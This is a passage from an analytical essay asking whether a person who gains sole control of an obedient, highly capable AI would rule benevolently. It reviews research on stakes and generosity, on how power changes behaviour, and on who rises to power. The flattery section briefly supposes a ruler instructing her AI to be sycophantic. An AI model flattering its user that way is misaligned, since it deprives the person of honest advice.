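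Everyone received the same sum, so the experiment is evidence about the level claim but not the slope claim. Recipients gave 17% of the money to charity, close to the 22% of €1,000 that the Spanish students promised. Ordinary people can evidently be generous with sums that matter to them, though the share they give tends to fall as the sum rises.

### When the other person can respond

The ultimatum game with the highest stakes took place in poor villages in northeast India. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) had villagers divide 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410). A summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), puts the largest sum at around a year's income. At each higher stake, villagers offered their partners a smaller share of the sum but more money.

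Those falling offers are weak evidence about altruism. The experimenters had nudged people towards low offers to see whether partners would refuse them. Partners refused more than a quarter of the offers at the second-highest stake, but only one of 24 at the highest. A completely selfish person who foresaw this would also offer a smaller share of a larger sum.

The refusals are more informative. A partner who turns down an unfair offer gives up money to uphold a standard of fairness, and the villagers mostly stopped doing this when they had too much to lose. Andersen and colleagues ask how many people who would reject 1% of ten dollars would also reject 1% of ten million. If few would, a very rich ruler could keep nearly everything and still offer her subjects too much to refuse.

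The British television programme *Golden Balls* involved much larger sums. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose whether to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it equally. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. A contestant who cared only about money would never do better by splitting. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied the choices of 574 contestants. The jackpots went up to £100,150, and about half were worth more than three months of median British earnings.

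Overall, 53% of contestants split. For jackpots of up to £500, 73% did so. The rate then fell to about 45%, with no clear further decline above £1,500. If people simply became less generous as generosity cost them more, the rate should have kept falling, since stealing £50,000 gains far more than stealing £2,000. Perhaps contestants also felt worse about stealing larger sums.

But even £500 is more than most experimenters can offer, and contestants seem to have treated it as a small sum because they had hoped for much more. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts". In the early episodes, when contestants had seen little of the programme, they were more likely to split a given jackpot if the largest possible jackpot had been higher. Doubling that maximum raised the estimated probability of splitting by more than 12 percentage points.

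If people judge sums this way, a $10 million gift may seem small to a billionaire, though it would be enormous to most people. We may therefore learn little from it about what she would do with the largest thing she controls.

The result is also harder to interpret because the contestants were on television. They may have wanted to look kind or to avoid looking gullible, and anyone who expected the other to steal could look kind without giving up any money. Contestants could talk before choosing, and those who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do so. No other factor predicted their choices as well. These promises were to do one specific thing within minutes, in front of a national audience, which makes them different from a leader's general declarations of concern.

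### Good deeds at a discount

Most studies give each participant only one sum. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016) tested the same people with several sums. Residents of suburban Tokyo decided whether to give ¥300, ¥800 or ¥1,500 (about $2.50 to $12.50) to a partner, who would receive double the amount. The partner faced the same choice.

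When neither player knew what the other would do, 85% handed over the ¥300, and far fewer handed over the larger sums. The pattern held when participants already knew their partner had cooperated, so fear of being cheated can't explain it. It also appeared among students who played for ¥100, ¥200 and ¥400. People seemed to respond to how each sum compared with the others on offer, much as the *Golden Balls* contestants did. Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that many people like to think of themselves as good and will give up a little money to feel that way.

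The same Tokyo residents also played a single game in which they could give away any part of ¥1,000. Forty gave everything and 151 gave nothing, so we can test how well a good deed at each price distinguishes the two groups.

| Conduct in the single ¥1,000 game | Cooperated at ¥300 | Cooperated at ¥1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over everything | 90% | 82.5% |
| Handed over nothing | 71.5% | 24.5% |
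| Ratio | 1.3 | 3.4 |

If only these two groups are considered, an observer who started with a 30% estimate that someone belonged to the generous group would raise it to 35% after seeing her cooperate at ¥300, or to 59% after seeing her cooperate at ¥1,500. These percentages come from people's actual choices, unlike the figures used earlier to illustrate Bayes' rule. They suggest that a long record of small kindnesses should do little to persuade us that a leader would make a large sacrifice.

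### Lost wallets

The best evidence that people behave better when more is at stake comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theatres, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and other public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, the assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried off. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

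The researchers then waited to see whether anyone wrote to the owner. On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, but money raised the rate by about the same number of percentage points in countries with high and low rates.

In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15, and the reporting rate rose again. They asked members of the public and academic economists to forecast the US rates. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that employees would report more wallets as the money increased. The table compares the average forecasts with the results.

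| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallets reported, three countries together | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| Public's average forecast | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| Economists' average forecast | 69% | 69% | 66% |

Forecasters overestimated how often people would return empty wallets and underestimated how often they would return full ones. We should therefore be wary of our intuitions, including cynical ones, about how people respond to temptation.

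Cohn and colleagues checked several selfish explanations for the effect of money. Security cameras, bystanders and differences in lost-property laws between American states did not explain it. Survey respondents did not expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet. Employees who reported a wallet also did not keep the cash, since the wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98% of the money.

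To measure concern for the owner, the researchers left the key out of some wallets with $13.45. A key is valuable only to its owner. Including it raised the reporting rate by 9.2 percentage points. This is one of the few comparisons in which only the stakes for the other person rise.

Concern for the owner can't easily explain why money had the same effect, because money is as useful to the finder as to the owner. The researchers therefore asked survey respondents how much keeping each wallet would feel like stealing. Respondents said that keeping a wallet with $13.45 would feel more like stealing than keeping one with no money, and that keeping one with $94.15 would feel even more like stealing. Whether the wallet held a key made no reliable difference to their answers.

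The earlier formula shows how this could make people more honest at higher stakes. Suppose an employee would pay $5 to avoid the trouble of writing to the wallet's owner. If her concern for the owner and her discomfort at stealing together amount to $1.10 for every dollar she keeps, she is 10 cents worse off for each dollar she keeps. With $10 in the wallet, that comes to only $1, so she won't write, but with $100 it comes to $10, so she will.

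Ethics Unwrapped, an educational website on ethics, raises another possibility, that the employee may have followed the example of the stranger, who had apparently decided not to keep the wallet. A stranger who gives up $94 sets a stronger example than one who hands in a key and a shopping list, so imitation might also explain part of the increase. The employees were also at work, and their jobs may have included looking after lost property.

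### Whose money it is

Someone who keeps a wallet takes money that belongs to a named person, while a dictator who keeps a windfall in a division game has at worst failed to give. In the wallet study, the discomfort of keeping the money seems to have risen fast enough as the amount grew to outweigh the temptation, which does not happen in most division games.

How much people give can depend on whose money it appears to be, even when the possible outcomes are the same. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that dictators were more generous when they chose how much to take from the other person than when they chose how much to give. A small experiment in Bangladesh, included in Larney and colleagues' data, tested both versions with stakes of about one day's wages and about a hundred days' wages. Dictators who gave from their own money offered a smaller share of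 the larger sum, by 1.1 standard deviations, but those who took from the other person's money showed no such decline. Only about twenty people faced the larger sum, so this contrast needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In a similar comparison of $5 and $20, the contrast was in the same direction but much less clear.

The title *High stakes: A little more cheating, a lot less charity* (Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues, 2018) fits the same distinction between honesty and generosity. People's generosity seems to fall more than their honesty as the sums grow.

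An actor who regards her power as earned is even less likely than the winner of a windfall to feel that keeping what she has is theft. Larney and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave less when they had earned the money. *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) studied another television programme, in which three contestants bargained over a jackpot that they had to split into unequal shares. Those who had contributed more to the jackpot claimed larger shares, were less likely to make concessions and took home more. A founder who believes she built her company will probably feel entitled in the same way, and more strongly as the company grows, because she can take credit for more.

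A finance minister who thinks of the treasury as the taxpayers' money is more like the employee with the wallet. If the wallet result carries over to him, he might be more scrupulous with large sums than with small ones. So it may matter a good deal whether a leader sees herself as an owner or a trustee, even if she cares about other people equally either way, though she can also persuade herself that what she holds was always hers.

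Even a ruler who feels like a trustee could do great harm through neglect. Keeping a wallet felt more like stealing when the keeper gained more, but not when the owner lost more. A ruler who ignores an epidemic takes nothing from the people who die, so her aversion to being a thief will not make her act if she doesn't care about them.

### From games to governments

Hardly any of these people held power over anyone outside the game. The main group who were unusually wealthy, though perhaps not powerful, were the millionaires whom Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy studied. *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards* reports that they had €100 each to share, which is at most 0.01% of what they had in the bank. The largest *Golden Balls* jackpot, about $175,000, is less than a five-millionth of a $1 trillion government budget. Someone who controls such a budget may also use it to buy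 loyalty or raise an army, which have no counterpart in a game.

The more important difference is how much the giver loses relative to what others gain. In a division game, one person loses a dollar for every dollar the other gains. A ruler with an obedient AI could often save a great many lives by giving up so little that she would never notice, and in the formula even slight concern for others would then be enough for her to help. The falling shares in division games are therefore a poor guide to her choices when she would lose almost nothing by helping, but a better guide when helping would mean giving up control.

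Yamagishi and colleagues doubt that their bargain hunters would behave the same way when lives are at stake. They imagine people who can pay a little to save a mouse, more to save a dog and a great deal to save a man, and they guess that few would save the mouse and let the man die. They did not test this guess. Adding a key to the lost wallet is a very small version of an experiment that would test it.

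## How holding power changes a person

The people who returned wallets or split jackpots made one decision, while a ruler may hold power for decades. Over that time she may come to care more about other people, or less. If power changes people, even an accurate judgement of a leader's character when she takes power could be a poor guide to what she does later.

### Three hypotheses

The nineteenth-century English historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. If he was right, holding power makes a person's motives worse, so that a ruler who sincerely cared about her subjects gradually stops caring.

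Dai asked why people say that power corrupts rather than that it reveals, since it lets the powerful drop a pretence of altruism they no longer need. He was thinking of Mao and of the early Chinese Communist Party, which seemed to want to learn democracy and freedom from the West. He later said more exactly that people follow their culture's morality while this helps them gain power, so in a culture that prizes altruism they will behave altruistically.

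Herd thinks secure power improves people. He accepts that powerful people have often behaved badly, but he blames the contest for power and the fear of losing it.

| What happens | If power corrupts | If power reveals | If secure power improves people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people gain power | Most behave worse | Selfish people behave worse, kind people don't | They behave worse if they must fight to keep it |
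| Nobody can punish them any more | They behave worse still | They act on wants they already had | They behave better |
| Decades pass in safety | They keep getting worse | They change little | They keep getting better |

Dai's hypothesis is harder to tell apart from Acton's than the table suggests. If almost everyone's altruism is a pretence, almost everyone will behave worse on gaining power, as Acton predicts. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how a leader behaved before she had power, when nobody was looking. If power corrupted her, she would have done some good in secret then, which she had no reason to do if she was only pretending.

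In a milder version of Dai's idea, people may have real empathy, mostly for those around them, and drop only the morality they adopted because others expected it. A ruler like this would stay loyal to her friends but become indifferent to strangers.

### Herd's argument from security

Herd's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Most people wish others more good than harm. He thinks this is true even of most people whom we would call psychopaths.
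2. People's behaviour depends largely on the circumstances they think they are in, and over time their character does too.
3. Fear and rivalry make people behave worse, and no ruler has ever been free of them. Most monarchs risked death, or the torture of their families, if they lost their grip on power.
4. A ruler with a loyal AI and no rivals would have nothing to fear. She would also have an honest adviser, and she could make everyone rich at almost no cost to herself.
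5. Her defensive and competitive instincts would then hardly matter. She would treat people better, and she would slowly become a better person.

The third step offers another explanation for the pattern Acton noticed. More powerful rulers have usually been in more danger, since a king has more to lose than a village headman and more people want his place. If danger makes rulers cruel, the most powerful could be the cruellest even if power itself doesn't make them so.

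Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes and a 1–10% chance of truly horrible ones, which leaves almost no chance of a mediocre future. He thinks the horrible outcomes would come mainly from a ruler who is a sadist or has almost no empathy. Herd allows for a bad transition period and stresses that he is very uncertain.

The argument has to be strong to support a probability as high as 90%. If it depended on three independent steps, each would have to be about 97% likely.

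But Herd has a second, shorter argument for the same conclusion. In his essay he wrote that a ruler's values when she took control were unlikely to determine the long-term outcome, because she would keep reflecting and changing. When a critic questioned this, he replied that he didn't expect anyone to change their values. He thought the average person's values, backed by great power and intelligence, would produce good results anyway, because the ruler would only need to care about people slightly more than she wished them harm and tell her AI to improve their lives.

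This second argument supports the level claim without relying on the slope claim. It is the stronger of the two because it doesn't require anyone's character to change. But slight goodwill is enough only if it doesn't conflict with something the ruler wants more. A ruler who mildly wishes her subjects well but strongly wants them to share her religion might make them rich and still not let them leave.

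### Complacency, status and flattery

Herd's critics doubt that comfort makes people better. In their experience, people often improve themselves because something goes wrong in their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it. A ruler whose AI could always supply a better distraction might never reach that point. One critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks an AI for and faces no difficulties unless he requests them. The child seems unlikely to become the best version of himself, and it isn't obvious that an adult would do better.

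Herd replies that the ruler doesn't need to care about self-improvement, only to tell the AI to make people's lives better. That may be true, but it defends his second route, and the claim that security improves people still has little support. He also argues that a ruler who is safe from violence will still hear people call her a tyrant and a buffoon. He thinks she will almost certainly ask her AI whether they have a point, which would help if she wanted to know the answer.

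Another objection is that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might reshape her subjects' culture to keep their opinion of her high. Herd concedes that this is a real concern but considers it far milder than the fear that a usurper will torture your children. He adds that the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them what they want. The ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire her, but Herd thinks this would hardly satisfy the desire for approval. That seems doubtful, since many rulers have enjoyed applause that people gave out of fear.

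The objection about flattery is the hardest to answer. Rulers have usually preferred advisers who agree with them, and they may want the same from an AI. Herd replies that a highly capable AI would flatter a ruler only if she asked it to. She would remember asking, and he thinks the kind of person who seizes power would find this weak. But he also admits that leaders gather flatterers, that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this tendency will lead them to tell their AI to be sycophantic. If so, the adviser in his fourth step may not stay honest for long.

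An honest adviser helps only if the ruler listens. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments in which powerful people tended to ignore advice and became worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *The loss of power* (Brion and Anderson, 2013) reports five studies of how powerful people judge their own support. Powerful people were more likely to overestimate that support, and those who did won fewer resources and lost their power. A ruler with secure power could keep making this mistake indefinitely, without the losses that most powerful people eventually suffer for it.

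### Approach and inhibition

Much of the experimental research starts from a theory that the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. The theory uses an older distinction between two systems that guide behaviour. The approach system moves people towards rewards. The inhibition system works like an alarm, interrupting what a person is doing and making her anxious and watchful.

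Keltner and his co-authors propose that power activates the approach system, which drives people to pursue rewards, because powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer constraints. Powerful people feel better, notice opportunities more, think more automatically and hold back less. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they pay closer attention to danger and to what others want.

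The theory gives some support to all three hypotheses. It implies that powerful people more often treat others as a means to their own ends and behave in socially inappropriate ways, which fits Acton. It also implies that they behave more consistently because they adjust less to the people around them, which fits Dai. And it allows that the effects may depend on how stable a person's power is and whether she has to account for her conduct, so Herd could be right that safety matters.

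Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes an experiment in which Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked half of 66 participants to write about a time when they had power over somebody, and the other half about a time when somebody had power over them. They then did a task while a fan blew in their faces. About two thirds of those who had written about having power pushed the fan aside, compared with fewer than a third of the others.

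In the other experiment, Keltner's team put people into groups of three and picked one at random to rate the other two during a dull task. The researchers then brought in a plate of five cookies. The raters were far more likely than the others to take the last cookie, and a hidden camera recorded them eating with their mouths open and scattering crumbs.

Weaker restraint would explain both pushing a fan aside, which harms nobody, and taking the last cookie, which leaves less for someone else. So people who become less restrained may not care any less about others.

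Guinote (2017) reviews the research since 2003 in *How Power Affects People* and proposes a change to the theory. She argues that power makes people pursue their most important goals harder, and that these goals come from their role or character more often than from a desire for pleasure. This is close to the view that power reveals character, except that a person's job can also supply the goal. A powerful official who sees protecting public health as her job might then work harder at it than a less powerful one would.

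### Leaders who could help themselves

Since David Kipnis's work in the 1970s, psychologists have often studied power by putting people in roles that control what others receive. Bendahan and colleagues cite Kipnis (1972) for the finding that power makes people self-serving, entitled and less emotionally involved with those below them. Mead et al. (2018) suspect that narcissism, and entitlement in particular, explains the link between power and corruption.

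The most famous experiment on how power changes people is one of the least reliable. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo tossed a coin to divide 24 students into guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. The guards soon became abusive and he had to stop the experiment, but other researchers have since questioned its validity.

Bendahan and colleagues wanted to know whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. They assigned power at random, because observing people who already hold office can't settle the question. In their first study, they made 162 business students in Switzerland the leaders of other, anonymous students in the same room. Each leader decided once how to divide real money.

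By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 points and reduce the follower's pay by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and reduced the follower's pay by 180. Others had three followers instead of one. Taking extra always reduced the total payout, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained.

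The table gives the estimated probability that a leader took extra.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

More followers and more options each made leaders more selfish, by about the same amount. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, and they explain how with a formula. Suppose a leader starts with L and gains g for every step x that she takes at her followers' expense. Others accept steps up to some limit n, and each step beyond it causes her discomfort worth d. Her satisfaction is

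L + g·x − d·max(x − n, 0)

The last term is zero until she passes the limit. After that, she goes further only if the gain from each step, g, is larger than the discomfort it causes her, d. If a step gains her $5 and causes her $7 worth of discomfort, she stops at the limit. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power reduces the discomfort. If the discomfort falls to $4, she takes as much as her options allow.

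The three hypotheses differ over what happens to d. According to Acton, it shrinks as power grows. Dai would say that much of it was only ever fear of how others would react, not discomfort, and that this fear disappears once they can't react. Herd would expect the genuine discomfort to grow as the leader became safer.

But the experiment did not measure d, and leaders might have taken more even if d never changed, because the fourth option gave them more to gain as well as more power. For example, a leader who would give up 100 points to avoid thinking of herself as a cheat would refuse an extra 50 points but accept an extra 150, although her conscience is the same in both cases.

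Having more followers causes a similar problem because it spreads the harm. In the researchers' second study, a leader with one follower could gain 50 points only by cutting that person's pay from 70 points to 10. A leader with three followers could gain the same amount and leave each of them with 50. Someone who hates to leave anyone with almost nothing might refuse in the first case and accept in the second.

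### Breaking one's own rule

The second study followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, Bendahan and colleagues asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose the more generous option, and 3% said a responsible leader would take extra. The researchers told everyone these results and then appointed leaders.

The 168 leaders in the final sample made five decisions in each of three stages. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them received two more followers, and in the third they also received the option to take an extra 150 points. The other 96 kept one follower and the same three options throughout. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader took extra in all five rounds of a stage.

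| Stage | Leaders who gained power | Leaders who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First: equal power | 20% | 14% |
| Second: two more followers | 25% | 13% |
| Third: a more profitable option as well | 39% | 15% |

The rise in the second stage is small and might be due to chance. The rise in the third is much clearer, but the largest possible gain also tripled at that point. The results therefore fit a stronger temptation with no change in conscience at least as well as they fit a conscience weakened by power.

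The researchers also counted how many leaders broke a rule they had endorsed themselves. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not take extra, 81% of those who gained power took extra at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those who still had only one follower and no extra options. Extra power made hypocrisy more common, but many leaders were hypocritical without it. We therefore learn rather little about a leader from her description of how responsible leaders behave, even when she gives it before she has any power to defend.

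### Who changes and who doesn't

If power reveals character, knowing a person's character beforehand should help us predict what she does with power. Bendahan and colleagues cite two studies that found this. DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and Ceranic (2012) found that people with a weak moral identity, for whom being moral is not an important part of who they are, were more likely to act in their own interest when they had power. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found something similar in people with an exchange orientation, who keep track of what they give and receive, compared with people with a communal orientation, who respond more to what others need.

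In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2013) note that the effects of power are not always predictably negative, and that power gives people more freedom to express themselves.

Bendahan and colleagues measured participants' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before the game, expecting honesty to protect leaders against the effects of power. Honest leaders took less at the start. As their power grew, honesty had no detectable protective effect, and their selfish decisions increased about as much as other leaders' did. This counts against the view that power merely reveals character, though the questionnaire may partly have measured how honest people like to appear.

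The effect of power on the growth of selfish decisions was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone, measured in saliva before the game, as in those with low testosterone. This doesn't justify testing politicians' testosterone, because the result comes from one group of students and concerns how strongly people react to power, not whether they care about others. But it does suggest that the same amount of power can affect two people very differently because of traits they already had.

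The effect of power also seems to depend on what the powerful person is thinking about. The University of Michigan's *As power grows, so does generosity* describes experiments in which Leigh Tost, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni and Hana Huang Johnson varied how powerful people felt and asked them to divide resources, mostly money, between themselves and others. When participants knew that their decisions would affect other people in the future, those who felt more powerful were more generous. Tost's explanation is that powerful people feel responsible for looking after others when they notice that those others depend on them.

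This is the best evidence here that power can make people behave better. It fits Guinote's account, in which power strengthens whichever goal is foremost in a person's mind. It gives less support to Herd, because the participants became more generous when they noticed that other people depended on them, and nothing suggests that they felt safer. A ruler who never has to meet her subjects may seldom notice that they depend on her.

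### Social class

People who argue that power corrupts often cite a 2012 paper by Piff and colleagues that linked higher social class to less ethical behaviour. Bendahan and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence about people who have high status or receive it in an experiment. Two later attempts to replicate the paper's results failed.

Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) then tested the broader idea on a much larger scale in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior*, running eight studies on representative samples from several countries, with up to 37,136 people. Egloff says they simply wanted to replicate the earlier results, which seemed plausible to them.

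People of higher class were more likely to donate to charity and gave a larger percentage of their income. They were also more likely to volunteer and to help others. In a game that 1,421 people played with a stranger, higher-class players were more trusting and more trustworthy. The size of the differences varied by country and type of behaviour, but the researchers never found the negative effect that the earlier studies had led them to expect.

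Most of these data are self-reported, and some respondents may have exaggerated their kindness. Even so, the claim that higher class makes people less ethical looks weak. A psychology journal that had published work supporting the claim rejected the paper, which is a reason to suspect that the published studies of class are one-sided.

Piff (2013) reported five studies in which people of higher social class felt more entitled and were more narcissistic. They might still give more to charity, since a person may think she deserves her fortune and also enjoy being generous with it. In one of the studies, prompting upper-class participants to think about equality lowered their narcissism to the level of their lower-class peers. If a brief prompt can do that, the trait is probably less fixed than the word "narcissism" suggests.

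This should not much affect our view of rulers, because wealth is different from power over other people. A poor prison guard may have far more control over other people's lives than a rich retired dentist.

### Studies that only make people feel powerful

Many experiments on power asked people to write about a time when they had power, as Galinsky's participants did, or to imagine having it, rather than giving them any. Researchers then measured what they did next. In a 2010 study by Joris Lammers and his colleagues, described in Scientific American, people who felt powerful judged hypothetical acts of speeding or cheating on taxes less harshly in themselves than in others. People who felt powerless judged themselves and others by roughly the same standard.

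Bendahan and colleagues caution that remembering power may differ from having it at the moment of decision, that participants may guess what the researchers expect and play along, and that the outcomes are often hypothetical or involve very little money. Guinote is less concerned, and writes that the different ways of creating power in experiments generally have similar effects. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who act as managers in a laboratory can guess what researchers expect just as easily as people who write an essay about having power.

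Galinsky's study compared people who had spent several minutes recalling a time they had power with people who had done the same for a time someone had power over them. The difference might have come entirely from the second group. The groups were also small, with about 33 people in each, so the measured gap of 33 percentage points could easily reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 10 to 56 points.

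These studies are reasonable evidence that feeling powerful makes people act more readily, but poor evidence about how people with real power would treat those who depend on them. The same caution applies to the Tost experiments, which also varied participants' sense of power, so a reader can't consistently dismiss the studies of hypocrisy on these grounds and accept the one on generosity.

### Brief power and lasting power

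The evidence on brief power best supports a modest version of the view that power reveals character. Power weakens restraint, and people then pursue whatever they already want or happen to be thinking about. When they can take money from others, they act more selfishly on average, so Acton was right about the direction of the change. But these experiments don't establish that anyone's motives got worse.

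Dai's stronger claim, that altruism is only a mask, goes too far. Of the leaders who gained power in the Bendahan study and had said that a responsible leader would not take extra, 19% never took extra in the last two stages. They made ten anonymous decisions in a row in which selfishness would have earned them more money and no follower could punish them. They knew that researchers would see the data, but so did the leaders who took extra.

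The same study is some evidence against Herd's view. The leaders had no rivals, and their followers could not overthrow them or retaliate. They still took more as their power grew, so people can behave badly without being afraid or competing for power. Herd could reasonably answer that these leaders were not secure in the sense he means. They were students who would lose their power when the session ended, and they had a use for the money. No leader earned more than about $98, and a ruler who owned more than the world now produces would have no reason to cheat anyone for that amount.

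We can learn little about lasting secure power from the experiments, mainly because they were so short. Herd predicts that people improve over decades, and Acton's hypothesis is also most worrying on that timescale. The leaders in the Bendahan study made fifteen decisions. That was enough time to give in to temptation, but hardly enough to develop a different character, forget what it was like to depend on others, or spend years among people who never contradicted them.

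*Differentiating Social and Personal Power* distinguishes power over other people from independence from them, and reports that the two have opposite effects on stereotyping. Experiments usually keep them apart, and a laboratory leader mostly has power over others. The secure ruler with the obedient AI would have as much of both as anyone could, and no experiment has put a person in that position.

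We also can't tell whether power corrupts just by looking at people who ruled for life. They held power long enough to change, but they also had rivals, needed supporters and grew old, so either power or fear could have made them cruel.

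## Who gains power

Rulers may behave badly because ruthless people are more likely to become rulers. If ruthless people want office more than others do, or win it more often, the people at the top will be worse on average than the people below them, even if power changes no one's character. Rulers could also be kinder than other people, if voters or party committees preferred kind candidates.

Bendahan and colleagues excluded this effect from their experiment by appointing leaders at random, but anyone predicting how rulers will behave has to account for it.

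### Three promotions

*What is malevolence?*, an essay on personality traits that would be dangerous in powerful people, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. Suppose 5% of people are worryingly malevolent, 10% are strong altruists and 85% are neither. Suppose also that, compared with people who are neither, malevolent people are three times as likely to be promoted, perhaps because they take credit for other people's work, and strong altruists are half as likely.

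Each group's share after one promotion is its current share times its relative chance of promotion, divided by the total across all groups. Before the division, the altruists go from 10 to 5, the malevolent go from 5 to 15, and everyone else stays at 85. These add up to 105, so the malevolent are now 15/105, or about 14%. The same calculation applies to each later promotion.

| Promotions won | Strong altruists | Malevolent | Neither |
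|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| One | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| Two | 2% | 34% | 64% |
| Three | 0.6% | 61% | 38% |

All of these ratios are invented, and the result depends on them. If the relative chances were 0.9 for altruists and 1.2 for the malevolent, three promotions would leave 7% altruists and 9% malevolent, close to their shares of the population. With chances of 1.5 and 0.5, the top would be 28% altruists and 0.5% malevolent.

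Malevolent people must also keep their advantage from one promotion to the next. Suppose they are three times as likely as ordinary people to win the first promotion, equally likely to win the second, and half as likely to win the third because their colleagues have found them out. They would then make up only 8% of those at the top.

Bayes' rule applies here because winning a promotion is evidence about the winner. Evidence of strong altruism as informative as the hidden sacrifice in the earlier example would raise the 0.6% in the table to only about 6%, but it would raise the 7% under the milder ratios to about 48%. How much a good deed should reassure us about a leader therefore depends partly on how she reached her position.

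Herd relies on the values of an average person and puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%, but the people who gain power may not be average. Suppose 5% of the population is malevolent. If malevolent people are about 1.3 times as likely as others to win each promotion, they will make up about 10% of those who have won three. Someone who gains sole control of a highly capable AI will probably have won more than three such contests.

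### Psychopaths and narcissists

The advantages psychologists have measured look smaller than those in the table. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples to study psychopathy, which involves callousness, lack of guilt, boldness and impulsiveness. People with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but Iowa State University (2018) reports that the researchers consider the link weak. Credé said they had found no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

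Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, conclude that organisations fail to screen out psychopathic men at all, while women who act in stereotypically male ways are penalised for it. The same trait can therefore help one person and hold back another, depending on what the people making the appointment expect.

*What is malevolence?* cites a more alarming comparison from Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), who combined samples totaling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopathic. In samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, the estimate was 12.9%. This difference is close to the table's rise from 5% to 14% after one promotion.

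The 12.9% figure from the professional samples is difficult to reconcile with a weak link between psychopathic traits and leadership. If the traits follow a bell curve and leaders score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average, a conventionally small difference, the share above the same cut-off rises only from 4.5% to 6.7%. Reaching 12.9% would require a difference of nearly 0.6. The professional samples may have been unusual. The 4.5% estimate for the general population is also uncertain, since it falls to 1.2% with a checklist that heavily weights criminal behaviour.

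Even a weak link between a trait and promotion could matter at the very top. If people with the trait were 1.2 times as likely as others to win each promotion, the difference would be hard to notice at any single promotion, but they would be about 6.2 times as likely to win ten in a row.

Narcissists, who have an inflated sense of their own importance and crave admiration, also become leaders more often than other people. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, reports that extraversion explains their advantage in becoming leaders and that they are no more effective in the role. Groups seem to choose people for being outgoing rather than narcissistic, but they still end up with some narcissistic leaders.

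Narcissists often make a good first impression and then lose favour as people get to know them. Babiak and colleagues (2010) found something similar in psychopaths at work. They managed people poorly and got bad reviews from their subordinates, but they communicated well and sometimes received high appraisals from their supervisors. Such people should do better where superiors, rather than subordinates, decide who rises.

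People who run for office can differ from others before voters choose among them. In Germany, Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for state parliaments a short questionnaire on their general tendency to pursue their own interests at others' expense. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. Voters had not yet chosen among the candidates, so they can't have caused this difference. But students differ from candidates in age and much else, so testing whether more selfish people run for office would require a comparison with similar people who never ran.

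Most of these studies rely on self-reports, and a skilled liar can describe herself as kind. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that research on psychopaths also relies heavily on people who were diagnosed or imprisoned. They worry most about callous people who control their impulses, because such people have no reason to see a therapist and rarely commit the kind of crime that leads to a conviction. The studies probably undercount these people.

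### How dictators rose

Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people often reach power because they want it obsessively and because their traits may help them win it. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, all of whom built personality cults and seem to have enjoyed their victims' suffering. But they admit that historians may notice signs of cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. They also name several people who rose within autocratic systems and ruled comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius.

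The route to power may explain part of the difference. Marcus Aurelius became emperor by adoption, so he did not have to destroy a series of rivals first. Revolutions are at the other extreme. *What is malevolence?* cites Colgan's (2013) argument that revolutionary politics favours people who are ambitious, ruthless and willing to take risks.

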